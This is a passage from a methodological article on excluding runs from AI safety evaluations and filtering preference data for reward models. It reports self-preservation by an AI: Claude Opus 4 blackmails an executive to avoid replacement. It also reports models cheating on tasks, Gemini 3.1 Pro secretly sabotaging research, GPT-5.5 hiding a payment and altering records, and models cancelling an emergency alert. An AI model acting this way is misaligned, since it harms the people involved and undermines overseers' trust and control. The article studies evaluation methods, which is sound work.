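METR's standard method is a composite strategy, and counting cheated runs as successes is a treatment-policy strategy. Discarding them resembles the principal stratum strategy, but the two should not be confused, according to the guideline. Patients who stop taking a new drug often differ from those who stop taking the old one, so researchers who drop both groups compare different kinds of people as well as different drugs. Discarding cheated runs distorted the comparison of the two equal models at the start of this section in the same way.

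AI evaluators have an advantage over clinical researchers because they can have both models attempt every task several times. A patient in a typical trial receives only one of the treatments, so nobody knows how they would have reacted to the other. An evaluator can find the tasks on which either model tends to cheat and drop them for both. The comparison is then fair, although it covers only the remaining tasks, which might include few long ones.

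The hypothetical strategy is also more practical for AI than for medicine, because an evaluator can close the loophole and run the model again. For example, CAISI suggests removing leaked answers from the environment and limiting internet access. The evaluator can then measure what the model does without the loophole instead of guessing, provided the fix doesn't also block legitimate work. CAISI found that models mostly used the internet to install software, so it decided to run its coding evaluations offline and to allow package installation and selected sites in its cybersecurity evaluations.

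A clearly named strategy can still be a poor choice. Fleming (2025) regrets that the guideline has led many trials to propose hypothetical, while-on-treatment or principal stratum strategies for their main outcomes, in ways that rely on what happened to patients after randomization. EIWG's *Questions to ICH E9 WG* (2025), a list of unresolved issues with the guideline, reports a view that only the treatment policy strategy can cover events that nobody identified in advance. This is awkward for evaluators because models find new ways to cheat. A broad definition like METR's helps, but reviewers still have to decide which unfamiliar shortcuts it covers.

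### Runs in which the model says it is being tested

A model that recognizes a test might behave better than it would in real use, so evaluators have a reason to remove runs in which its output identifies the situation as a test. But the remaining runs don't show how the model would have behaved in the removed ones if it hadn't recognized the test.

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* describes an experiment in which Claude Opus 4 played an email agent at a fictional company. The model learned that an executive was about to replace it and that the executive was having an affair. In one version, the instructions also told it to consider whether it was in an evaluation or a real deployment. The percentages that Anthropic reports for 500 runs correspond to these counts:

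- In 107 runs, the model said the situation was real, and it blackmailed the executive in 59 of them (55.1%).
- In 324 runs, it said it was in an evaluation, and it blackmailed the executive in 21 (6.5%).
- In the other 69 runs, it did not commit itself.

Leaving aside the 69 runs, the blackmail rate is 80/431, or 18.6%. If an evaluator also removes the 324 runs in which the model mentioned an evaluation, the rate rises to 55.1%. It would be tempting to report 55.1% as the rate for a model that believes the situation is real, but the 324 removed runs could have gone in several ways if the model had believed that:

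| Assumption about the 324 removed runs | Blackmail in the 107 kept runs | Blackmail in the 324 removed runs | Rate over all 431 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No blackmail | 59 | 0 | 13.7% |
| Same behaviour as before | 59 | 21 | 18.6% |
| Same rate as in the kept runs | 59 | 179 | 55.2% |
| Blackmail every time | 59 | 324 | 88.9% |

The kept runs are identical in every row, so they can't show which row is right. The third row would be right if the model's belief about the situation were the only relevant difference between the two groups. But reasoning that leads towards blackmail may also make the model more likely to call the situation real. In that case, changing its belief might change its behaviour much less than the difference between the groups suggests. Anthropic also cautions that a model's stated reasoning may not reflect the process that produced its actions.

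Some evidence suggests that the kept runs aren't typical. Without the instruction to consider whether it was being tested, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 86% of runs in one version of the replacement scenario and 96% in another. Anthropic suggests that the model normally assumes the situation is real. Even so, the 55% rate in the kept runs is well below 86%, so either the instruction or the selection of runs probably had an effect apart from the model's belief that the situation was real.

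Removing test-aware runs doesn't always raise the rate of bad behaviour. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) tested models as research agents in a fictional AI laboratory, where the agent had objected on ethical grounds to an experiment. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the work in 11 of 20 runs. In 12 runs it mentioned that the scenario might be an evaluation, and it sabotaged the work in 7 of those and 4 of the other 8. Removing the 12 runs would lower the rate from 55% to 50%. The 95% confidence interval would widen from 34–74% to 22–78%, so the evaluator would lose precision and learn little about the effect of awareness.

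An evaluator can also decide that a whole test is too unrealistic to use. In the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, Anthropic withholds the full results of three groups of scenarios, including blackmail, because in all three the model often said it was being tested. Anthropic expected that the model had also noticed the test in many other runs without saying so, because the scenarios were so similar. Withholding everything is at least more consistent than keeping only the runs in which the model said nothing. But bad results could still have been informative. A high rate of blackmail would be worrying even in a test the model recognizes, just as Gemini's sabotage in 7 of 12 test-aware runs is.

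A model's written remarks are an unreliable sign of whether it knows it is being tested. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that Apollo Research, another testing organization, found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5 did. OpenAI's system card warns that the newer model may have noticed without saying so. Whether or not it noticed, a filter based on such remarks would keep more of GPT-5.6 Sol's runs, and a comparison of the two models' filtered scores could reflect a change in what the models write more than a change in how they behave.

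Anthropic used a different kind of filter for a more extreme scenario, in which a model could let an executive die by cancelling an emergency alert. To exclude models that misunderstood the situation, Anthropic ran a control version in which the models had no reason to want the executive dead, and left out any model that cancelled the alert in more than 1% of those runs. This is safer than deleting runs from the main test after seeing what the model did in them, but it could also exclude a model that understood the situation and was reckless.

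The filter left ten of the 16 models, and Anthropic concluded that the majority were willing to take actions that led to the executive's death. If "willing" means doing so at least some of the time, nine of the ten models qualify. The conclusion then survives the exclusions, because nine is a majority of all 16 even if none of the six excluded models would have done so. But only seven models did so in more than half their runs. If "willing" requires that, the conclusion may fail, because seven is not a majority of 16.

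### Refusals

A refusal can be a failure, a success or an obstacle to measurement, depending on the question. For someone buying a coding agent, an unjustified refusal is a failure. In a safety test, refusing a harmful request is usually the right response, and removing refusals makes the model look worse. If a model sabotages a project in 5 of 20 runs, refuses in 10 and does as it was told in 5, removing the refusals raises the sabotage rate from 25% to 50%. Lynch and colleagues keep refusals in the denominator and report them as a separate category.

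A run can also contain both a refusal and a serious failure. In one of their scenarios, GPT-5.5 worked for a fictional founder who was closing his company and had paid himself $35,000. The model sent investors a distribution figure that the company's lawyer had not approved, drafted a reply that left out the payment, and removed the payment from the company's records. It refused only when the founder asked it to rewrite old board minutes. A filter that deleted every run with a refusal would also delete the record of these earlier actions.

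When evaluators test whether a model can do something dangerous, counting refusals as failures could make a capable model look harmless, and dropping them leaves only the tasks the model was willing to attempt. Testing a version that refuses less often is better than either. OpenAI gave METR both the final GPT-5.6 Sol and what OpenAI called a "railfree" version, presumably one with fewer safeguards.

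### Runs that contain no measurement

Excluding a run is easiest to justify when a technical fault ends it before the model can affect the result, because the interruption is not evidence of what the model can do. For example, METR says it often has to restart some of the roughly 1,000 runs in a time-horizon evaluation because its infrastructure breaks or a task needs fixing.

The clinical-trial guideline makes a similar distinction. If a trial ends before researchers can observe a patient's outcome, the outcome is missing data, which they should address in the statistical analysis. If the patient switches to another drug, that is an intercurrent event, and the researchers should decide in advance what it means for the result. By the same reasoning, an evaluator can replace a run ended by a power cut, but should decide in advance how to count a crash caused by the model's own commands.

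When a model runs out of tokens, the units of text it reads and writes, whether to exclude the run depends on the purpose of the token limit. METR sets such a limit and checks afterwards whether the model had enough tokens. If the limit was only meant to save the evaluator money, a run that hits it shows little about what the model could have done, and the evaluator can repeat it with a higher limit. If the evaluation is meant to measure what the model can achieve on a fixed budget, the run is a failure and should stay in the data.

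A transcript, the full log of what an agent did, can often show which of these happened when an error message alone can't. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reports that AISI increasingly analyses transcripts to supplement its pass rates.

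## Removing preference pairs from reward-model training

Before training a reward model, developers often delete preference pairs whose labels look wrong. They have no reference answers showing which of two replies people prefer, so they mostly use other models to identify suspect labels. These exclusions are therefore outcome-dependent and can remove real preferences along with mistakes.

### How filters choose the pairs

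*Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compares 13 cleaning methods in a benchmark called PrefCleanBench. Eight of them look for labels that conflict with a model's output.

Two of these use the reward gap. The developer trains eight models on the dataset itself, each from a different random seed, averages their reward gaps for each pair, and flags a fixed share of the pairs, those with the smallest average gaps. This share doesn't depend on how many labels the models' scores contradict. If the scores contradict 15% of the labels and the developer removes 30% of the pairs, half of the removed pairs have labels that match the scores.

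Four methods use a vote among six public reward models that scored well on a leaderboard. A model votes against a label if it scores the rejected response higher than the chosen one. The majority rule flags a pair when at least four of the six models vote against its label, and the unanimous rule flags it only when all six do.

The last two use a language model as a judge. GPT-4o reads the prompt, then both responses in random order, and scores each from 1 to 10. It flags the label if the rejected response gets the higher score.

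Each rule has one version that removes the flagged pairs and another that swaps their labels. The other five methods use rules of thumb about the quality of prompts and responses, such as how much a prompt helps a model predict the response.

### How a 70–30 split becomes certainty

In the earlier example, 70 of 100 annotators preferred response A to response B, which gave a best-fitting reward gap of ln(70/30), or 0.85. If a filter removes a share *f* of the 30 minority labels and none of the others, the gap becomes

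ln(70 / (30(1 − *f*))) = 0.85 − ln(1 − *f*)

Removing half the minority labels therefore adds 0.69 to the gap whatever the original split was, and removing nine-tenths adds 2.30.

| Labels for B that remain | Share of all labels removed | Best-fitting gap | Predicted share who prefer A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0% | 0.85 | 70% |
| 15 | 15% | 1.54 | 82% |
| 3 | 27% | 3.15 | 96% |
| 1 | 29% | 4.25 | 99% |
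| 0 | 30% | No finite value | Approaches 100% |

With no labels for B left, the gap grows without limit, as in the earlier logistic regression. Developers can prevent this by regularising, which means adding a penalty for extreme values. If the penalty is half the squared gap, it lowers the gap only slightly with all 100 labels, from 0.85 to 0.81, and holds it at about 3.1 with the 70 remaining labels. A penalty a tenth as strong gives 0.84 with all the labels and 4.9 with the 70. Removing every label for B therefore makes the size of the gap depend on the developer's choice of penalty instead of on the raters.

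The larger gap also affects the language model that the developer trains with the reward model. The standard method maximises reward minus a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the language model's starting behaviour. At the optimum, the odds of producing A instead of B are the starting odds multiplied by exp(gap/β). If the two responses started out equally likely and β is 1, the language model produces A 70% of the time without the filter and 82% of the time after the filter has removed half the minority labels. If β is 0.5, the figures are 84% and 96%. At the value of 0.1 that Yeh and Li used, the language model would produce A almost every time at the optimum even without a filter, so this training step can also suppress a minority preference.

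### Filtering with a model trained on the filtered data

A developer can also run the trimming loop described earlier with a reward model in place of the mean, but this can reinforce the model's mistakes.

Suppose a dataset has 100 pairs, each with a long, wrong answer and a short, correct one. Hurried annotators labelled the long answer as better in 60 of them. If the reward model can distinguish the answers only by length, it fits the labels best by scoring the long ones higher by ln(60/40), or about 0.41. A filter that drops the 20 worst-fitting pairs in each round removes only pairs from the 40 that were labelled correctly.

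| Stage | Wrong labels | Correct labels | Gap in favour of the long answer | Labels that the model agrees with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 | 40 | 0.41 | 60% |
| After one round | 60 | 20 | 1.10 | 75% |
| After two rounds | 60 | 0 | No finite value | 100% |

A developer who watched only the last column would think the data were getting cleaner.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *DT2IT-MRM*, use a loop that relabels many of the disputed pairs instead of dropping them. Their reward models score responses to prompts that include images. Each round of cleaning has three steps:

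1. Several reward models estimate how strongly each pair supports its label. Among the pairs that they collectively dispute, the half with the strongest opposition have their labels swapped.
2. The current reward model scores every pair. If it agrees with the label, the pair stays without further checks.
3. If it disagrees, several multimodal language models compare the two responses twice, with the order reversed the second time. The majority verdict becomes the new label, and the pair disappears only if the vote is tied.

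The developer then retrains the reward model, repeats the last two steps on the whole training set and retrains again. A reward model trained on the initial 470,000 pairs had an overall accuracy of 79.4% on three benchmarks. Adding five public datasets without cleaning them brought the total to 942,000 pairs and lowered the accuracy to 75.5%. Two rounds of cleaning left 929,000 pairs and raised the accuracy to 80.5%. Cleaning shrank the set by only about 1.4%, so most of the improvement probably came from changing labels.

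The panel in the third step rechecks labels only where the reward model disagrees with them. In the example of long and short answers, the panel would see the 40 correct labels and ideally confirm them, but it would not see the 60 wrong ones unless the first step had already swapped them. The cleaning may also have moved some labels away from human judgement. On the smallest benchmark, which has 170 items and comes from the same project as one of the five datasets, accuracy was 92.9% with uncleaned data and 89.4% with cleaned data. The difference is about six items, so it could be chance.

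*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) goes further. It starts with labels that record whether each step of a mathematical argument is correct, and replaces a label with the model's own score whenever the two differ by more than a set threshold. The full method, which also corrects labels before training, raised the average F1 score (a measure that combines accuracy on correct and incorrect steps) from 30.4 to 57.4 on a separate test of step correctness. Whether a mathematical step is correct does not depend on the model's score, so a test like this can show whether training on those scores has reinforced an error. For a question of taste, a similar test would need new human labels that had not passed through the filter.

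*Two Minds Better Than One* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2025) tested self-filtering more directly. The researchers swapped 40% of the training labels at random and let a single reward model drop the pairs with the highest loss in each batch. It reached 67.6% accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark of preference pairs, compared with 64.4% for a standard reward model without a filter, so self-filtering seems to have helped. Their own method, Collaborative Reward Modeling, reached 74.4%. It trains two reward models side by side, and each chooses the low-loss pairs that the other learns from. The researchers attribute the difference between the two filtering methods to confirmation bias, since a model that selects its own data tends to keep the examples that fit its current errors.

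### What PrefCleanBench measured

Yeh and Li cleaned four public datasets and trained language models on the original and cleaned versions. Their main experiments used Llama 3 8B, a small open model, and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The results therefore show how filtering affects the trained language models, and are only indirect evidence of how it affects a reward model. A reward model not used in the cleaning scored the language models' responses, with higher scores meaning better responses.

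| Pairs removed | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Smallest reward gap | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Model judge | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| Majority vote | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Unanimous vote | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |

Removal by majority vote had the highest average reward of all 13 methods on every dataset. It raised the average reward in 30 of the 32 combinations of eight training algorithms and the four datasets. With four other base models, it raised the average reward in all eight combinations of model and dataset for Anthropic-HH and PKU-SafeRLHF, but in only three of eight for the other two datasets.

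On PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about harmful requests, Yeh and Li report an average reward of 3.27 after unanimous-vote removal, about half the 6.32 without cleaning. This result is hard to explain, because the majority rule removes every pair that all six models dispute, along with others, and it raises the score to 8.48. Suppose 20% of the labels are wrong and each of the six models independently judges 80% of pairs correctly. The majority rule then removes 19% of the pairs and leaves 2.5% of the remaining labels wrong, while the unanimous rule removes 5% and leaves 16% wrong. On these assumptions, unanimous removal should improve the score by less than majority removal does, giving an average reward between 6.32 and 8.48.

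Two other reward models also gave the unanimous version much lower scores than the uncleaned one, so the choice of scoring model doesn't explain the drop. A single unlucky training run also seems unlikely to be the cause, since swapping the labels under the unanimous and majority rules gave scores of 3.20 and 3.18. Yeh and Li do not explain the drop. The runs might share a technical fault, or the pairs whose labels only four or five models contradict might be unusually damaging once the clearer cases are gone.

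Removing disputed pairs generally worked better than swapping their labels. Yeh and Li read 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that the majority rule flagged and 50 that it kept, and their findings suggest why. Many of the flagged pairs had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions with no information about the products. Swapping the labels doesn't fix a poor prompt, and some of the flagged pairs were labeled correctly to begin with.

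### The choice of share and the choice of judge

The reward-gap filter needs a removal share, and Yeh and Li tried four:

| Share removed | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| 10% | 6.14 | 3.99 | 6.00 | 5.66 |
| 20% | 5.93 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| 30% | 6.33 | 3.84 | 5.88 | 6.40 |
| 40% | 6.06 | 3.73 | 5.87 | 6.54 |

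Removing the same share of preference pairs from every dataset never beats removing none, when results are averaged over the four datasets. Removing 20% comes closest, scoring 0.03 points lower. The main results look better because Yeh and Li chose the share for each dataset after seeing how the trained models performed. They removed 30% from Anthropic-HH and 20% from the others, which raises the average to 0.08 points above no cleaning.

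Picking the best share after seeing the results exaggerates its benefit. If all four shares were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the best score would still be about one standard deviation above the average. The scores for Anthropic-HH go up, down, up and down again as the share grows, which is roughly what chance would produce. Yeh and Li give no error bars from repeated training runs, so readers can't tell how much of the variation is real. Choosing the share on one set of prompts and reporting the result on another would avoid the exaggeration.

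They conclude that the best share to remove is between 20% and 30%, but their evidence is mixed. They varied the share for two filters on four datasets, and average reward peaked at 20% or 30% in only three of the eight cases and at 10% in four. Their other measure, the win-tie rate, agrees better with the conclusion, peaking at 20% or 30% in five cases. The win-tie rate is the percentage of 200 test prompts on which GPT-4o rated the answer from the model trained on cleaned data at least as highly as the answer from the model trained on the original data. Ties count in favour of cleaning, so two equally good models would score above 50%.

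Whether a filter appears to help can also depend on which reward model scores the results. The reward-gap filter appeared to help on three datasets, but the two additional reward models reversed that result on PKU-SafeRLHF and HelpSteer2. Another method, which removes pairs according to how much the prompt helps a model predict the chosen response, was slightly worse than no cleaning on PKU-SafeRLHF in the main results, but one of the additional reward models rated it the best of the 13 methods.

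That additional model is not fully independent of the filters either, because it belongs to the same family as one of the six voters. When related models clean the data and score the outcome, a score may be high partly because the language model has learned the preferences they share. Yeh and Li compared GPT-4o's verdicts with human ones on 50 examples and found strong agreement, but that check covered only one filter on one dataset.

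### Do badly fitting pairs damage training?

The case for filtering is stronger if the pairs it targets do harm. Zhang, Jing and colleagues tracked the loss on each pair over several passes through the data and sorted the pairs into three groups. Most pairs had a consistently low loss. Others had a high loss and low accuracy because the model kept predicting the opposite of the label. In a third group, the loss fluctuated widely and predictions were close to chance. People also struggled with some of these pairs in a manual check.

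The researchers trained separate reward models on subsets of each group and on the full dataset, then used each reward model to train a language model. GPT-4 compared the language models' answers with reference answers.

| Pairs used for the reward model | Helpfulness: win / tie / loss | Harmlessness: win / tie / loss |
|---|---|---|
| Low loss | 40.7% / 37.7% / 21.6% | 64.3% / 18.0% / 17.7% |
| Full dataset | 32.0% / 43.0% / 25.0% | 40.3% / 39.0% / 20.7% |
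| High loss | 20.3% / 49.7% / 30.0% | 34.0% / 46.0% / 20.0% |
| Fluctuating loss | 25.3% / 27.3% / 47.4% | 23.3% / 58.7% / 18.0% |

Training on a subset of low-loss pairs gave better results than training on the full dataset, so the other pairs seem to have hurt. But the high-loss labels can't all have been reversed. A reward model trained only on reversed labels should push a language model towards more harmful answers, yet the language model trained with the high-loss group's reward model won 34% of harmlessness comparisons and lost 20%. The high-loss labels may have contained real information about harm, although the language model could also have improved for some other reason.

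GPT-4 is a single judge with its own preferences. Low-loss pairs probably have the most conventional labels, and a conventional judge will favour a language model that learned from them. The experiment therefore shows that high-loss pairs made the answers worse by GPT-4's standard, but not whether the people who labelled those pairs would agree.

### Mistakes and minority views

Some researchers treat disagreement with a model as a rough measure of error. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran Cleanlab, a program that looks for suspicious labels, on five datasets. It flagged 1.4% of labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% in HelpSteer, 6.1% in UltraFeedback, 39% in HH-RLHF (the dataset that PrefCleanBench calls Anthropic-HH) and 48% in SHP.

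The last two figures can't be read as error rates. A program that knew nothing about people's preferences would disagree with about half of all two-way labels. The HH-RLHF count of 321,600 samples is exactly twice the number of training pairs that Yeh and Li give for the dataset, so the program apparently judged each response separately. A rejected response may be good but have lost to a better one, so deleting it as an error would misinterpret the annotator's label.

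Yeh and Li acknowledge that automated cleaning could "remove minority viewpoints". The 70–30 split could arise because everyone prefers A and 30% of the labels are mistakes, or because 30% of people prefer B. The 100 labels would be identical in both cases, so a filter can't distinguish them using the labels alone. Deleting all the labels for B would remove errors in the first case, but in the second it would erase the preference of 30% of people.

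Showing annotators the same pair again, once they have had time to forget their first answer, would help to separate the two. If each label independently has probability ε of being a slip, an annotator gives two different answers with probability 2ε(1 − ε).

| True split of opinion | Slips per label | Observed labels | Annotators who contradict themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100–0 | 30% | 70–30 | 42% |
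| 75–25 | 10% | 70–30 | 18% |
| 70–30 | 0% | 70–30 | 0% |

In the middle row, about 7.5 of the 30 labels for B are mistakes and the other 22.5 are real preferences. The correct reward gap is ln(75/25), or 1.10. Deleting seven or eight labels for B would give nearly the right answer, but deleting 15 would overshoot to 1.54, and deleting all 30 would remove three real preferences for every mistake.

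Asking annotators the same question again doesn't catch mistakes they make consistently. An annotator who is fooled by a confident tone will probably be fooled by it again. When one of the responses contains a checkable error, such as code that doesn't run, the developer can test for it directly. A reviewer who doesn't know the model's score can also ask annotators for their reasons.

Who disagrees also matters, especially for safety judgements, because some groups have more to lose from a harmful answer. Suppose 100 people judge which of two jokes about a religion is less offensive, and 20 of them belong to that religion. Of the other 80, 64 choose A, while only 6 of the 20 believers do. The total is again 70 to 30, but 70% of the believers choose B, compared with 20% of the others. That difference is more than four standard errors, so random slips are a very poor explanation.

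If a filter deletes the 30 labels for B, the believers' share of the data falls from 20% to 9%, and every remaining label from a believer contradicts what most believers think. The developer can't detect this from the 30% exclusion share and needs a record of who gave each label. Yeh and Li define the preference data in PrefCleanBench as a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response, so the benchmark's filters can't check for this change.

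Many disputed pairs may be neither labelling errors nor minority views. In the HelpSteer2 example of a greeting with two generic replies, neither reply is better, so there is no correct label to miss and no minority view worth protecting. Yeh and Li found something similar in the harmlessness data when both responses were harmful. The single judge had to favour one and kept the pair about half the time, while the six reward models tended to disagree and were more likely to remove it. Deleting such pairs seems reasonable if the developer wants examples of good behaviour. But if language models will receive the same kind of request in use, the reward model still has to learn which of two bad answers is worse.

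### Changing the weight of a pair instead of deleting it

Pan and colleagues propose SelectiveRM, which decides during training which labels to ignore. Their data are ratings of single responses, not comparisons. At each update, the method works as follows:

1. It represents every prompt and response as a point, so that similar texts lie close together.
2. It calculates a cost for matching each recorded label to each of the reward model's predictions. The cost is low if the texts are similar and the label agrees with the prediction.
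3. It finds the cheapest way to match a set share of the data and leaves the rest unmatched.
4. It updates the reward model using only the matched part.

The method still excludes data, but it recalculates the matches each time, so it can later use a label that it ignored early in training. Pan and colleagues injected errors into the training labels of three datasets but not the test labels. Compared with ordinary training, SelectiveRM reduced the mean squared error from 0.083 to 0.063 on HelpSteer, from 0.120 to 0.107 on UltraFeedback and from 0.089 to 0.057 on PKU-SafeRLHF. The best competing method scored 0.066, 0.108 and 0.062, so other ways of handling noisy labels provided much of the same benefit.

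The best share to match was roughly one minus the share of wrong labels. The researchers knew the error rate because they had added the errors themselves, but a developer with real data would have to estimate it. SelectiveRM also assumes that a correct label agrees with the labels on similar texts, and Pan and colleagues acknowledge that systematic errors could break this assumption. A consistent minority preference also disagrees with the labels on similar texts, so the method may ignore it as if it were an error. An experiment with artificial errors can't show how often this happens.

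Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, give every preference pair an adjustable weight that starts at 1. Their method also uses a small, trusted target set that represents what the reward model should get right. It trains a reward model, calculates how a small change in each weight would have changed the final loss on the target set, adjusts the weights to reduce that loss, and repeats. Weights can't go below zero, and a pair whose weight reaches zero is excluded completely.

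The researchers tested this on about 155,000 votes from Arena, the public leaderboard formerly called Chatbot Arena, with a target set of 6,796 pairs about science, mathematics and coding. On separate test pairs, weighting gave a loss of 0.578, compared with 0.619 for the best method that kept or deleted whole pairs. Giving each response a 50% chance of being preferred would produce a loss of 0.693, so both reward models were still quite uncertain about this material. The deletion methods did much worse when they kept only a small share of the data. The pairs they kept were skewed towards longer responses, which may have taught the reward model to rely on length when scoring.

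The researchers learned weights with a 0.5-billion-parameter model, and these also improved models of up to 7 billion parameters, so a developer may not have to repeat this compute-intensive step for every model. In another test, they added votes that Arena had flagged as coming from bots or adversarial users, and weighting restored most of the lost performance in almost all cases.

Weighting doesn't remove the ambiguity in a 70–30 split. If the 30 minority labels each get a weight of 0.5, the best-fitting gap is 1.54, the same as if the developer had deleted half of them. The advantage of weighting is that the target set makes the standard explicit. If the set comes from experts, pairs that help to predict expert opinion get more weight, and if it leaves out a group of users, nothing in the method protects that group's labels. People can at least check a few thousand target pairs carefully,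 which isn't practical for 155,000 votes.

### Why filtered test pairs flatter a reward model

A developer who cleans a dataset before splitting it into training and test pairs also cleans the test set. Suppose a reward model prefers A in the 70–30 example and the test labels split the same way, so the model agrees with 70% of them. If the developer deletes half of the test labels for B, accuracy rises to 70/85, or 82%, without any change to the model. Deleting all 30 raises it to 100%.

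The wrong model can also score better on the filtered test. The table compares the average loss of a reward model trained on all the labels with that of one trained after a filter deleted half the labels for B. A lower loss is better.

| Reward model | Predicted share who prefer A | Loss on all 100 test labels | Loss on the 85 filtered test labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on all labels | 70% | 0.611 | 0.506 |
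| Trained on filtered labels | 82% | 0.656 | 0.466 |

The model trained on all the labels does better on the full test because it predicts the actual split. But the model trained on the filtered labels does better on the filtered test, because the rule that filtered its training data also removed the test labels that contradict its predictions. The two models have the same accuracy on each test, since both always pick A.

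The problem is smaller, but still present, when someone else has filtered the test by a different rule. Yeh and Li report that RewardBench's creators manually removed pairs with incorrect labels, so the benchmark probably contains fewer disputed cases than ordinary preference data. When Zhang, Jing and colleagues swapped 40% of the training labels in HH-RLHF, their method improved accuracy by 9.9 points on RewardBench and by 1.1 points on HH-RLHF's own test labels. The two tests also differ in their prompts and responses, so the difference in filtering may explain only part of that gap.

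## Setting and reporting a limit on exclusions

An evaluator who sees the scores before choosing an exclusion rule can pick the rule that gives the answer they prefer, perhaps without noticing. Psychologists have measured how much this freedom distorts results, and their disagreements about outliers are useful to anyone writing an exclusion rule.

### Choosing the rule after seeing the results

At the usual 5% significance level, a test comparing two equal groups has a 5% chance of a false positive, which is a result that shows a difference where none exists. Suppose an evaluator compares two equally good models under five exclusion rules and reports any rule that gives a significant difference. If the five results were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. In practice the five analyses would share most of their data, so the chance would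 be lower but still above 5%.

Even one fixed rule can produce too many false positives. Bakker and Wicherts (2014), in *Outlier removal, sum scores, and the inflation of the type I error*, simulated comparisons of two groups using artificial and real psychological data. The data were sum scores, which total a person's marks on a test's items, much as a benchmark score totals passed tasks. They removed scores beyond a cutoff, measured in standard deviations from the mean, and then ran a *t* test, the standard test for a difference between two averages. With a cutoff of two standard deviations on a short, difficult test, more than 20% of comparisons gave a false positive. The problem was especially bad when researchers could change the cutoff after seeing its effect.

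Bakker and Wicherts recommend keeping the outliers and using a test that is robust to them. One such test compares the ranks of the scores, and another compares trimmed means using a standard error adjusted for the trimming. Both kept the false positive rate near 5% in the simulations and lost little power when the data had no outliers.

### Rules that are blind to the hypothesis

Researchers who remove outliers can use one cutoff for all the data or a separate cutoff for each group. André (2021), in *Outlier Exclusion Procedures Must be Blind to the Researcher’s Hypothesis*, found that both practices are common in experimental psychology. André's simulations drew all the data from one distribution and split them at random into two groups, so there was no real difference between them. The simulations covered samples of 50, 100 and 250, normal and skewed data, and three ways of identifying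 outliers. Separate cutoffs produced false-positive rates as high as 43%, while a shared cutoff never raised the rate.

Setting a separate cutoff for each group exaggerates chance differences between them. Suppose two groups of equally fast agents happen to average 28 and 32 minutes, and a researcher removes any run more than 20 minutes from its own group's average. This rule removes a 50-minute run from the faster group but not the slower one, and a 10-minute run from the slower group but not the faster one, so the gap widens. André concludes that an exclusion rule should be blind to the hypothesis, which here means setting and applying it without regard to which group a data point belongs to.

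Karch (2024), in *Outliers May Not Be Automatically Removed*, replied that blind rules also fail when the groups really differ. Karch gave one group an advantage of 0.8 standard deviations and removed points more than two standard deviations from the overall mean. With normal data and a sample size of 250, this underestimated the difference by 18% on average, and the 95% confidence interval contained the true difference only 56% of the time. The shared cutoff removed mostly low scores from the weaker group and high scores from the stronger one, which pulled the averages closer together. Blind removal also gave false positives in 61% of comparisons when two skewed groups had equal means but one had four times the variance, using a cutoff of three standard deviations.

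In another reply, *The Appropriateness of Outlier Exclusion Approaches Depends on the Expected Contamination*, Villanova (2023) defends separate cutoffs when a shared one would worsen selection bias. For example, if one model usually takes 10 minutes and another 40, a shared limit of 60 minutes would remove mainly genuine runs by the slower model.

All three papers concern rules that exclude data based on the measured value. AI evaluators can often avoid the dispute because they may be able to tell from a log that a machine failed, without looking at the score. Karch would likewise correct or delete values that an analyst can identify as errors, and use robust methods for other outliers.

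### A procedure for evaluators

1. State the estimand, the claim and the threshold at which the claim would fail.
2. Write the exclusion rule before scoring any runs, including how to treat cheating, refusals, crashes and timeouts.
3. Have someone apply the rule without seeing the scores or the models' names.
4. Once those decisions are final, ask a second reviewer to score the excluded runs as far as the transcripts allow. Count the exclusions by reason, model and outcome.
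5. Calculate the result with and without the excluded runs.
6. Compare the exclusion share with the worst-case tolerance.
7. Recalculate the result under other rules that a reasonable evaluator could have chosen.

The third step is hard to do perfectly. A log that ends with a command deleting the user's files reveals the outcome. A script that reads only error codes avoids this problem, but it may be unable to determine whether the agent caused the error.

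### Two models with 60 exclusions each

Suppose an evaluator wants to know how often an agent changes files it was told to leave alone. A developer claims that its new model, B, does this in fewer than 2% of runs and less often than its old model, A. The evaluator runs each model 2,000 times. An exclusion rule, written in advance, removes every run that ended in an error or has no verdict from the automated grader. A reviewer applies the rule without seeing scores or model names.

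The rule excludes 60 runs, or 3%, from each model. In the remaining 1,940 runs per model, A has 44 failures (2.27%) and B has 24 (1.24%). The difference is statistically significant (*p* ≈ 0.014), and the one-sided 95% upper limit on B's rate is about 1.7%. Both of the developer's claims appear to hold.

The first warning is that the exclusions exceed the worst-case tolerance. For the claim that B's rate is below 2%, that tolerance is 0.77%, or 15 runs, and the evaluator has excluded 60. The second reviewer then reads the excluded transcripts.

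| Model | Reason for exclusion | Runs | Failure | No failure | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Machine failed before the agent's first action | 40 | – | – | – |
| A | Grader gave no verdict | 14 | 1 | 13 | 0 |
| A | Agent's command crashed the machine | 6 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| B | Machine failed before the agent's first action | 20 | – | – | – |
| B | Grader gave no verdict | 10 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
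| B | Agent's command crashed the machine | 30 | 21 | 6 | 3 |

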